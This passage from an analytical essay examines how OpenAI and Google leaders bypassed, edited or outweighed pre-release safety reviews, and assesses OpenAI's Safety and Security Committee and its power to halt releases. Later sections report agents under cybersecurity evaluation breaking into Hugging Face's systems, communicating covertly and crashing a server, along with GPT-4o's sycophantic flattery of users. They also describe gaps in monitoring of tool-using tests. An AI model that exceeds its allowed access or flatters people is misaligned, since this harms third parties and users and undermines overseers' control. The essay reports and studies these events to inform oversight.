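An AI company's *flagship model*, its most capable or best-known product, can have the same role as a star scientist. It earns money, attracts investors and recruits, and makes the company's executives famous. By the time reviewers report a finding, executives may have spent heavily on training the model, promised it to customers and announced a release date. Like Hamsten, they would then be judging something they had already backed. The conflict of interest may affect more people than at a university, because reviewers who own shares in the company also profit from a successful launch.

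A star salesperson can threaten to join a competitor if a manager is too strict. A model can't, but delaying it can cost the company the same business because customers can leave.

The analogy is weaker on evidence, because a safety finding is often a forecast. Suppose reviewers correctly put the chance of serious harm from a release at 5 per cent. If leaders release the model anyway, 19 times out of 20 no serious harm occurs and the reviewers seem too cautious. Over ten such releases with independent risks, the chance of at least one serious harm is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. Leaders could still ignore good advice for years without seeing serious harm, and wrongly conclude that the advice was bad.

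Finance has a similar problem, because an investment can fail through dishonesty or bad luck. Hamdi, Kalda and Pal (2023), in *External Labor Market Punishment in Finance*, used data from more than 5,000 US employers between 2011 and 2018 to see how workers fared after losing their jobs. In finance, workers fired for misconduct went on to earn 2.8 to 8.6 per cent more than similar workers who had lost their jobs through no fault of their own. In other industries, they earned 4.4 to 8.1 per cent less. Hamdi and colleagues suggest that misconduct costs finance workers less because customers can't easily tell it from bad luck when a product depends on future cash flows. In support of this, they found the effect only in finance-related jobs, not among people doing other work at the same firms. If they are right, leaders who override a safety forecast may also escape blame, since they can attribute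 any harm that follows to bad luck.

Some safety findings concern past events rather than forecasts, such as whether a model wrote working attack code in a test or whether testers got past its safeguards. Reviewers can check these findings much as the Bell Labs committee checked Schön's graphs, and they closely resemble misconduct findings.

A slow misconduct investigation usually helps the star, who can keep working until it ends. But a slow safety review delays the model's launch if the company has to wait for it, so leaders have a reason to rush the reviewers instead of stalling them. If the company can launch without waiting, there is no adverse finding to override while the review is unfinished.

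Finally, misconduct procedures give an accused scientist the benefit of the doubt, but a company doesn't have to give its model the same protection. It can postpone a release on a reasonable suspicion and ask those who want to launch the model to show that it is safe enough. Developers should still be able to challenge a faulty test, and a needless delay hurts both customers and the company. But a chief executive who releases a model despite an unresolved warning can't say, as Hamsten could, that acting on the warning risked ruining an innocent person's career.

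## How OpenAI and Google leaders treated safety reviews before launches

OpenAI and Google both had staff who reviewed new models before public release. In four releases between 2022 and 2025, executives or managers reportedly bypassed this review, nearly bypassed it, changed what the reviewers wrote, or gave more weight to other evidence.

Some of the evidence is sworn testimony from *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of betraying its charitable mission. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. The rest comes from the companies' statements and from press reports, many of which rely on anonymous employees.

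| Release | What happened to the review | Sworn testimony | Company accounts | Press reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Skipped | A former OpenAI safety employee | Microsoft denied using GPT-4, then reportedly confirmed it | Former OpenAI employees, some of them named |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | Nearly skipped | OpenAI's former technology chief; Altman's general denial of dishonesty | OpenAI played the matter down | Conflicting |
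| Google's Bard, 2023 | Finding edited | None | The manager's written reply | Anonymous employees |
| GPT-4o update, 2025 | Finding outweighed | None | OpenAI's detailed admission | Anonymous employees, who largely agree with OpenAI |

Each release could be described as something less than a full launch. The release in India was a test, GPT-4 Turbo was a new version of an existing model, Google called Bard an experiment, and the GPT-4o change was one of many updates. These descriptions were partly fair, but a safety review covers only the releases someone submits to it, and the person who decides what to submit may also want the launch to go ahead.

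### GPT-4 in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had a joint Deployment Safety Board. According to Microsoft, the two companies set up the board's processes in 2021 and agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release. The board reviewed GPT-4, but there is a dispute over whether Microsoft had already given users in India access to the model.

Rosie Campbell, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that Microsoft deployed a version of GPT-4 through Bing before the board had evaluated it, AIChief reported. She did not think this model was very dangerous, but she was concerned about the precedent because she wanted OpenAI to have safety processes that people reliably followed by the time its models became more powerful.

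Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had given a similar account in a 2024 *New York Times* article that the NZ Herald republished. Repeating what others had told him, he said the safety board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, then did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing it more widely.

At least one user had complained in public, writing on Microsoft's support forum on 23 November 2022 that the chatbot had told him "you are irrelevant and doomed" (Fortune, 2023). The complaint doesn't establish which model produced the reply, and Microsoft's explanations have changed. In February 2023 it told Semafor that it had been testing a chat feature based on "earlier models" in India since late 2020. In 2024 its spokesperson Frank Shaw said the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. Microsoft later confirmed that it had tested GPT-4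 there, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. If that report is right, Microsoft's confirmation and Campbell's testimony are fairly good evidence that the test began without the board's approval.

Altman's role is less clear. Microsoft ran the test, and none of these accounts shows that he agreed to it beforehand. The complaint against him is that he didn't disclose it afterwards. The journalists Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *OpenAI #16*, reported that an employee took Tasha McCauley, an OpenAI director, aside after a board meeting and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Altman had spent many hours briefing the directors without mentioning it.

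Madhyamam Online also says that OpenAI had advised against the Indian test, but this may be a confusion with a warning about Bing. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI*, which summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report, says that OpenAI warned Microsoft about the risks of building GPT-4 into Bing, and that Microsoft went ahead. OpenAI's warnings about Bing were only advice to a much larger company that was paying many of its bills.

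That relationship also weakened the joint board. If Microsoft ignored the board, only OpenAI could object, and it had strong reasons not to fall out with its main investor. The first outsiders to notice a problem were the chatbot's users, who did not know that anyone was supposed to have reviewed it.

### GPT-4 Turbo and the legal department

OpenAI released GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4, in November 2023. The main witness is Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. The court played her recorded testimony in May 2026.

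Mira Murati testified that Sam Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided a new model did not need to go to the Deployment Safety Board (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*). When a lawyer asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "No". She had checked with Jason Kwon, who had joined OpenAI as its general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing". To be safe, she made sure the safety board reviewed the model.

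Murati knew firsthand what Altman and Kwon had each told her, but she could not know what Kwon had told Altman. Her testimony is therefore stronger evidence that Altman's statement was wrong than that he knew it was wrong, since he might have misunderstood Kwon. But she also described a wider pattern, testifying that Altman would tell one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*.

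She also runs a competitor of OpenAI, which gives her a possible motive to criticise Altman. But she criticised the directors for firing him as well, and said their decision had put OpenAI at risk of falling apart. Someone who only wanted to damage Altman would have had little reason to say that.

Peters does not name the model. The link to GPT-4 Turbo comes from a 2023 memo by Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, which records his sworn testimony from October 2025, a lawyer for OpenAI asks about a section of the memo on Altman, Murati and Kwon's opinion about the safety board, and calls it "the Turbo matter".

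Every screenshot in that section of the memo came from Murati. Sutskever had not spoken to Kwon and did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone to the board. The memo is therefore not independent of Murati's testimony, and the two together prove little more than her testimony does alone. Sutskever said the experience had taught him "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge".

### Separating the episodes

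Some reports mix up GPT-4 Turbo with the Indian test and with another dispute about GPT-4. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*, describes that other dispute. In winter 2022, Altman reportedly told OpenAI's directors that the safety board had approved three somewhat controversial additions to GPT-4. Helen Toner, one of the directors, later learned that it had approved only one. The Decoder appears to date this dispute about a year too late, since it reported that Altman gave the directors incorrect information during the launch of GPT-4 Turbo.

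| Episode | What Altman reportedly said or left out | Did the safety board review it first? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Test in India, 2022 | He did not tell the directors that Microsoft had bypassed the safety board. | No, according to Campbell. |
| Additions to GPT-4, winter 2022 | He told the directors that the safety board had approved all three. | It had approved one of the three. |
| GPT-4 Turbo, 2023 | He told Murati that the legal department had exempted the model. | Yes, according to Murati. |

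Accounts also conflict on whether GPT-4 Turbo had a review. Hagey's reporting, as thezvi summarises it in *OpenAI #12*, suggests that it did not. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, took the same position at the trial. Piedmont Exedra reported that he asked David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, to assume that Altman had released the model without a review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one. Schizer, whom Musk's side was paying $1,500 an hour, replied that no board could accept such conduct, even if the model turned out to be safe.

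Murati's account deserves more weight than either of these because she testified under oath about something she had done herself. If she is right, half of Molo's assumption was false, and OpenAI did not release an unreviewed model. Schizer's objection to the false statement would still apply.

Still, the model nearly skipped the safety board's review. Murati was Altman's subordinate, and most people in her position would probably have accepted what the chief executive told them about the lawyers' view. If she had, the board would have had no chance to make a finding. An exemption can prevent an adverse finding even faster than Rochester's narrow inquiries did. OpenAI could have closed this gap with a rule that every new model goes to the board, or that only the board can grant an exemption, in writing. The drawback would be some unnecessary reviews of minor changes.

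### Altman's answer and the directors' response

Altman testified on 12 May 2026 that he disagreed with testimony portraying him as dishonest (Ortutay and O'Brien, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*, 2026). Molo asked him whether he was completely trustworthy, and he replied, "I believe so." When Molo said that business associates had called him a liar, Altman said he had heard people say that (Bloomberg, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*, 2026). In these answers, Altman rejected the general accusation but did not explain why he and Kwon had given Murati different accounts. An OpenAI representative has separately dismissed the GPT-4 Turbo matter as not a big deal.

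A verdict for either side in Musk's lawsuit would not have settled whether Altman misled Murati. Musk's central claim, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, was that OpenAI and Microsoft had in effect stolen a charity. The testimony about safety reviews helped his lawyers attack Altman's credibility. The trial still put evidence on the public record, as Dias's lawsuit did at Rochester. Without Musk's case, the public would have had to rely on journalists' sources for most of what Murati said.

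The former directors testified that their concerns went well beyond safety reviews. Toner said they had seen a "pattern of behavior" involving Altman's honesty and resistance to oversight. McCauley said they had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The test in India was one of the warning signs that led them to fire Altman in November 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

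Sutskever prepared his 52-page memo against Altman in secret. He sent it only to the independent directors, in a disappearing email, because he thought Altman would otherwise find a way to make the directors' discussions "disappear". Murati may also have had reason to be careful. By Hagey's account, after she criticised Altman's management, he brought the head of human resources to their one-to-one meetings until she said she would not share her criticisms with the board. A junior safety tester is unlikely to raise a concern openly if the company's chief scientist and chief technology officer feel they can't.

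But secrecy also left the evidence untested. The memo suggested people the directors might want to question, but Sutskever could not recall any discussion of questioning them. Anders Hamsten made a similar mistake at Karolinska when he rejected Bengt Gerdin's finding without asking him about the new records. Sutskever later called the process that led to the firing "rushed" and blamed the directors' inexperience.

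Employees protested the firing, and Sutskever signed a letter calling for Altman's return because he feared that OpenAI would otherwise collapse. Altman came back after five days, and Toner and McCauley left the board. Campbell testified that she was concerned that the new directors lacked the same kind of safety experience.

OpenAI's directors formally had more power over Altman than any misconduct committee has over a university president. They dismissed him but could not make the dismissal last, because the staff were loyal to him and the company depended on them. Dismissing the chief executive is also a drastic response to a skipped review. A director with the power to halt a single release might have dealt with the problem without threatening the whole company. OpenAI later gave that power to a board committee chaired by Zico Kolter.

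### Bard and the edited assessment

OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, and by early 2023 Google's managers were in a hurry to release a competing chatbot, Bard. All of the evidence about Bard's safety review comes from press reports and Google's replies to them.

Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported in *The New York Times* in April 2023 that two reviewers on Google's Responsible Innovation team had assessed Bard in March and recommended that Google block its launch because they believed it made inaccurate and dangerous statements. According to two anonymous sources, the team's director, Jen Gennai, then removed the recommendation from the reviewers' document and played down the risks. Google opened Bard to the public on 21 March.

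Gennai disputed this. She told the newspaper that reviewers were not supposed to say whether Google should go ahead, because Bard was an experiment. She also said she had corrected inaccurate assumptions in the assessment and added risks the reviewers had left out. The launch was not her decision alone, she said in *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), by Davey Alba and Julia Love. She had passed the resulting analysis to a group of senior leaders, who approved a limited release with extra safeguards and disclaimers.

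So both sides agree that Gennai changed the document. They disagree about whether her changes made Bard look safer or more dangerous.

Part of Gennai's defence is reasonable, since a company may want its reviewers to describe the risks and leave the launch decision to others. If that was Google's rule, she could properly have told the senior leaders that the recommendation was outside the reviewers' remit. Her defence is less convincing as a reason for changing what the reviewers had written about the risks. A manager who thinks the reviewers are wrong can explain why in a separate note. If she rewrites their assessment instead, the decision-makers can't see that anyone disagreed.

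If Google's leaders received only Gennai's version, they may have approved the launch in good faith, without knowing that two of the company's reviewers wanted to stop it. In that case, even a rule requiring them to follow every safety finding would not have helped, because they would have followed the edited version.

Alba and Love's sources described answers from Bard that worried people at Google. One employee who asked how to land a plane got advice that would have led to a crash. Another got answers about scuba diving that could have caused serious injury or death. In February an employee had posted an internal message, seen by nearly 7,000 people, that called Bard "worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it.

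These examples support the reviewers' view that Bard made dangerous mistakes, but they don't show that Google should have blocked the launch. Other chatbots made similar mistakes, and Google limited access to Bard at first and told users that it could be wrong. A senior leader who had read the original assessment could reasonably have approved a small release on those terms. That leader would have been openly overriding the reviewers' recommendation and would have been responsible for the decision. Google could also largely settle what Gennai did by publishing both versions of the assessment. If she added risks, as she says, the comparison would support her account.

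### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI has been much more open about its mistake with GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. In April 2025 it released an update that made the model *sycophantic*, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company said the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged them to act on impulse.

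Before the launch, the update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in an A/B test, which compared the reactions of a small group of users trying the new version with those of users who kept the old one. But some of the expert testers who talk to each model before release said that this one "felt" slightly off. They were worried about its tone, though nobody had formally identified sycophancy as the problem, and OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for it.

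OpenAI decided to launch the update because users who had tried it liked it, and later called this decision "the wrong call". The company finished releasing the update on 25 April, changed the model's general instructions late on 27 April to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

Reporting from inside the company mostly agrees with OpenAI's account, but it makes the testers' warning sound more specific. Kashmir Hill and Jennifer Valentino-DeVries reported in *The New York Times* in November 2025 that the staff responsible for the model's behaviour had found it too eager to validate users and keep them talking. In OpenAI's account, testers had only a vague sense that something was wrong. The update had done well in the A/B test partly because people who tried it were more likely to return to ChatGPT each day.

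By OpenAI's account, the decision was defensible but turned out badly. Executives had favorable numbers from many users and unease from a few people, and a company that cancelled every update a tester disliked would release very little.

The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they looked, because people tend to enjoy flattery, at least for a while, and so often rate a more flattering model well. OpenAI could not tell from the test whether users liked the update because it was more helpful or because it praised them more. The company had also started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it concluded that this had probably weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. It had trained the model partly to win users' approval, then treated their approval as a sign that the training had gone well. The expert testers were the only people in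 the process likely to tell helpfulness from flattery, because their job was to judge the model's behaviour.

OpenAI promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was testers' impressions and even if A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for sycophancy, let some users volunteer to try models early and announce even small updates.

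OpenAI has kept at least part of this promise. Its system card for GPT-5, the safety report published with the model in August 2025, included a sycophancy test on which lower scores are better. The main GPT-5 model scored 0.052, compared with 0.145 for GPT-4o. Early measurements from real conversations suggested that sycophantic replies had become 69 per cent less common among free users and 75 per cent among paying ones.

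Those figures show that OpenAI now measures the problem it missed, but they are little evidence of whether a tester's unease about a new, unmeasured problem would stop a launch. This is hard for outsiders to judge, because if OpenAI blocked a launch for this reason, it would look like any other delay unless the company explained it.

OpenAI still faces commercial pressure. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, told staff that the newer, safer version was not connecting with users, and that the company wanted 5 per cent more daily users by the end of the year. OpenAI's promise is a rule that its executives made for themselves, so they can still decide that a tester's objection is too vague to count. They will be under most pressure to do so when a model is popular with users.

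## OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and its power to stop a release

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, and OpenAI has promised the attorneys general of California and Delaware that the committee will keep this power. Executives would find it harder to ignore the committee than a tester who has doubts, because the committee's members are directors of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. The committee's power is probably the closest thing to a binding safety review at any AI company.

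The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, has testified that the committee twice formally asked OpenAI to delay models. But outsiders know little about how it works, and a serious safety failure at OpenAI in July 2026 happened during testing, before there was a release for the committee to stop.

### From advice to a veto

OpenAI's board created the committee in May 2024 to make safety recommendations to the full board. Its first members included OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024), who was therefore helping to oversee his own decisions. He left the committee later that year. In September 2024 the board gave the committee authority to oversee how OpenAI handles safety and security when it develops and releases models.

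OpenAI also wanted a new corporate structure that would make it easier to raise money. Its original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but it dropped that plan after pressure from the two attorneys general. Under the structure it completed in October 2025, the nonprofit, now named the OpenAI Foundation, controls OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. OpenAI Group's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation began with 26 per cent of the shares and Microsoft with about 27 per cent. But only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, and it can replace them at any time.

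The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose OpenAI's recapitalization in return for commitments. California's are in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, and Delaware's are in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Not For Private Gain, a coalition of critics, said in its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) that the outcome still went against OpenAI's charitable mission but was a substantial improvement on the original plan.

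One commitment lets the committee halt a release even "where the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit" it, so executives can't defend a launch just by pointing out that the model passed its tests. This would matter in a case like the GPT-4o update, when testers had doubts but no failed test. In an interview for *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel* (O'Brien, 2025), Kolter said that the committee's remit covered chatbots' effects on people's mental health as well as catastrophic risks.

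Another commitment requires the company's directors to consider only the mission when they decide a safety or security question. They "may not consider the pecuniary interests of stockholders or any other interest". An OpenAI director who gives up a large profit for the sake of safety therefore does not have to justify this to shareholders, as a director of an ordinary company might. The duty is harder to use against a director who votes for a risky release because a delay would be expensive. That director can say that the public will benefit from the model, or that OpenAI needs the income to pursue its mission.

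### Who can enforce the commitments

The committee's main legal power over the company comes from a contract between the company and the Foundation. Under the California agreement, this contract must give the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. If executives released a model against the committee's wishes, the Foundation could enforce the contract or replace the company's directors.

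| Commitment | Who can enforce it | How |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The company obeys the committee on safety | The Foundation | It can enforce the contract or replace the company's directors. |
| The committee keeps its power to halt releases | The attorneys general | They can go to court. |
| Company directors consider only the mission on safety questions | The Foundation and the attorneys general | The Foundation can replace the directors, and the attorneys general can go to court. |
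| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board, and the company publishes an annual report | The attorneys general | They can go to court. |

The San Francisco Superior Court decides disputes over the California agreement, and neither side can end it without the other's written consent. In Delaware, the attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, which in OpenAI's case means all of humanity. She should therefore be able to sue if the Foundation's directors neglect the mission, though her office's announcement describes no procedure for disputes.

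The California agreement does not let the state's attorney general halt a release. It also does not require OpenAI to tell the attorney general's office, or anyone else outside the company, when the committee asks for a delay or meets resistance. Officials can learn of these events at their regular meetings with OpenAI, including quarterly meetings with senior staff, but only if someone raises them. Employees and members of the public are not parties to the agreement, so they probably can't enforce it.

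It is also unclear how far OpenAI could weaken the committee. OpenAI promised that the committee would "continue to have" the power to halt releases, but the same paragraph requires OpenAI to give advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, which is a much weaker requirement than obtaining consent. If OpenAI announced a change and the attorney general objected, a judge might have to decide whether the promise or the notice clause prevailed.

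The mission-only duty may be the hardest commitment to enforce, because a court would need evidence of why the directors voted as they did. The court would also have little precedent to follow. According to an automatically generated summary of the 2025 article *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, no Delaware public benefit corporation had ever been held liable for failing to serve its public mission.

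### How safety advice reaches the top

Most safety findings at OpenAI start well below the committee. The *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's safety framework from April 2025, sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, for biological and chemical risks, cybersecurity, and AI's ability to improve itself. A model with High capability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with Critical capability also needs them during development. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate framework for complying with the law, but described the older document as still the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026).

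Staff test a model and send a report on its capabilities to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel. The group decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper testing. If the model is dangerous enough to need safeguards, the group also reads a report on them and judges whether they sufficiently reduce the risk. It can then recommend release, ask for more evidence, or recommend stronger safeguards or different release conditions.

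The recommendation goes to "OpenAI Leadership", which means the chief executive or someone the chief executive chooses. Leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk. It appoints the group's chair and members, who serve one-year terms, and it may decide without the group. OpenAI says it allows this so that the group cannot "filibuster", or block a decision by dragging out its review. That concern is reasonable, but a deadline for the group's advice would have addressed it without letting executives skip the advice.

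The group's recommendations on what to do are therefore advisory. It has slightly more authority over questions of fact, because it makes the final decision on whether the framework covers a model in ambiguous cases. It also determines whether a model has crossed a threshold, though OpenAI does not say whether executives can reject that finding.

The Safety and Security Committee can review leadership's decisions and demand reports, and the board can reverse a decision. So the committee could turn the advisory group's advice into a binding stop, if it hears about it. The framework gives the group no explicit right to take a disagreement to the committee, which gets its reports from the executives it oversees. Kolter also receives whatever the company's directors receive, but that won't help if nobody has told them either. Google's senior leaders may have had the same problem with Bard.

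Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, with limits for sensitive information, and can report suspected breaches of the framework. For major releases, OpenAI promises to publish its test results and its reasons for going ahead. It does not have to publish the group's recommendation, so outsiders may not learn of it if executives reject that recommendation.

There is also some doubt about who does the testing. The *Financial Times* reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

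### Kolter's testimony

When O'Brien asked in November 2025 whether the committee had ever halted a release or required changes to one, Kolter declined to answer because its proceedings were confidential. Six months later, he answered under oath at the *Musk v. Altman* trial. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes the trial transcript, in which he said the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". He said that on many other occasions, its requests for information or more data before its final review had also delayed the model. He added that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

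Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the committee functions in practice. He took part in the decisions, and Not For Private Gain, which is generally critical of OpenAI, accepted his testimony as evidence that OpenAI was keeping its promise about the halt power. His testimony also suited OpenAI, which, as a defendant, had an interest in showing that its oversight worked.

But the lack of pushback makes the testimony hard to interpret. Executives may respect the committee so much that they never argue with it, or it may only have asked for short delays that mattered little to them. Kolter does not name the models in his published answers, or give the reasons for the delays or their length. There is no public evidence that the committee has refused a launch that executives badly wanted, which would be the real test of its veto.

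The delays caused by questions may matter more than the two formal requests. If a model can't be released until the committee finishes its review, the committee can wait for enough evidence that the model is safe, rather than having to prove that it is dangerous. Executives who want to launch then have a reason to supply that evidence quickly. At least these models reached the committee, whereas GPT-4 Turbo nearly skipped the earlier Deployment Safety Board.

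### What staff noticed before the Hugging Face breach

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing for cybersecurity skills had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, an online platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that staff had seen signs of trouble for weeks. Not For Private Gain compiled the dates below from OpenAI's and Hugging Face's statements and from press reports. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own.

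| Date in 2026 | Warning | Response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May | A team noticed communication between agents that should have been working separately. | The team did not understand its significance. |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity evaluation. | They advised that stopping the evaluation "was not required". |
| 4 July | Agents crashed an internal server. | OpenAI patched it and resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July. |
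| 16 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an attack. | OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible and disclosed this on 21 July. |

There is no sign that an executive rejected a warning here. The people who investigated the activity in June concluded that the evaluation could continue, and it did. A rule making their advice binding would have changed nothing, because the advice was wrong.

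The signs were probably less clear at the time than they are in a table. But one employee later said that "related incidents have been happening for a while", which suggests that staff had become used to them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also says that the company concentrated its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest and did not monitor every test in which models used tools. The evaluations that led to the breach were among those it missed.

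Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether any of these warnings reached the Safety and Security Committee before the breach. The committee's power to halt releases was of little use, since OpenAI was not releasing anything. But the committee also oversees safety during development, so it could perhaps have ordered OpenAI to stop the evaluation. It would first have had to know there was a problem, and the responders apparently saw nothing worth stopping.

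The committee's role after the breach is slightly clearer. A spokesperson told Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) that OpenAI was reviewing the incident with external advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". This was a sensible job for the committee but an awkward one, because a full review would have to cover whether the directors had received the earlier warnings and supervised testing properly. The committee would then be overseeing an inquiry into its own work. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published a separate investigation, but it examined the agents' behavior.

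OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation in September. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he complained that OpenAI had redacted many important details and said it was "reckless" not to have taken stronger action once researchers knew what the agents were doing.

### The August pause

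Soon after the breach, OpenAI faced a separate problem with Astra, an unreleased model that had not taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

On 18 August OpenAI announced that for two weeks it had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned training run and much of its other work on Astra were still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety. The company told reporters that its new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face incident, although it had shown how urgent they were.

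The pause was expensive, and there is no public sign that the committee ordered it. OpenAI's announcement did not mention the committee. But OpenAI had committed in its Preparedness Framework to pause development if a model reached the Critical level. This suggests that a written threshold can influence executives even when they are free to interpret it. They also had other reasons to slow down. Several senior safety staff had recently left, and Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*). Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, called the pause a positive sign.

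OpenAI had not prepared for the Critical level as it had promised. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had crossed the threshold, but according to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI still had not added the safeguards that such a model would need. By then OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) had reported. It had meanwhile introduced new safeguards for Astra, but executives were choosing them while the model was waiting for release, when they had the most reason to accept weaker ones.

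One of the new rules could prevent a repeat of the June decision, when the evaluation continued because responders saw no need to stop it. When OpenAI's monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity, and they don't have to persuade an executive first. OpenAI can still change this internal rule, and it depends on the system raising an alert.

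OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August and released Astra in early September. According to *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian report of a TechCrunch story, the committee had the final say on that release. The committee presumably approved it, but Kolter had made no public comment on the recent incidents, and the public does not know what conditions, if any, the committee set.

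### Part-time directors on overlapping boards

The committee had four members in November 2025, all of them part-time directors. Kolter also runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff to help them oversee the company. It also cited the trial testimony of Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards. Taylor said the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization". He was answering a question about safety research, so he may not have meant that the Foundation had no role in oversight.

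OpenAI's agreement with California requires the company to lend the Foundation staff and other resources free of charge. If the two disagree about what the Foundation reasonably needs, the Foundation's board decides, so if the committee has no staff, the Foundation's directors are at least partly responsible. Borrowed staff would be better than none, but they would depend on the company for their pay and promotion. Part-time directors without staff of their own have to rely largely on what executives show them.

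The overlap between the two boards is a more serious weakness. In the summer of 2026 the Foundation had ten directors, and all except Kolter also sat on the company's board. By Not For Private Gain's count, six of the ten had commercial ties to OpenAI or its market. Two of those six, David Vélez and Robin Vince, joined in July and run companies that are OpenAI customers. Three of the committee's original four members under the new structure were directors of the company whose releases they could halt.

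OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to keep its mission and commercial success advancing together. The argument has some merit, because directors who attend the company's board meetings hear about products early and can raise safety concerns before a launch date is set, while two separate boards might waste months fighting. The company's directors also have to ignore profit when they consider safety. But they must think about revenue, investors and competition when they consider other business, and may find it hard to set these aside when a safety question comes up.

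The Foundation's board also has considerable control over the committee. In the California agreement, OpenAI named Kolter as chair at the time of the restructuring but did not promise to keep him there, and the agreement does not prevent the board from replacing other members. Altman has one vote on that board, so he would need the support of other directors to dismiss a difficult committee member. Most of those directors also help run the company's affairs. OpenAI had not responded to a request for details about how it would protect the Foundation's independence when Route Fifty published *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025).

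OpenAI has not published the contract, so the public can't judge how strong the committee's approval right is or tell what counts as a safety or security matter. A narrow definition might cover only public releases, while a broad one could include internal tests like those that led to the Hugging Face breach. California's attorney general is entitled to a copy of the contract and any material amendments, so at least one outside authority can check the wording. OpenAI's finance chief has told employees to expect a stock market listing in 2027 or sooner, and critics want the company to confirm that the contract will stay in force afterward.

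### Two promises due by October 2026

OpenAI had promised that by late October 2026, a year after its restructuring, a second director would serve only on the Foundation's board. On 9 September Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, announced that he was joining that board and the Safety and Security Committee. The OpenAI Foundation said he would attend the company's board meetings only as a non-voting observer.

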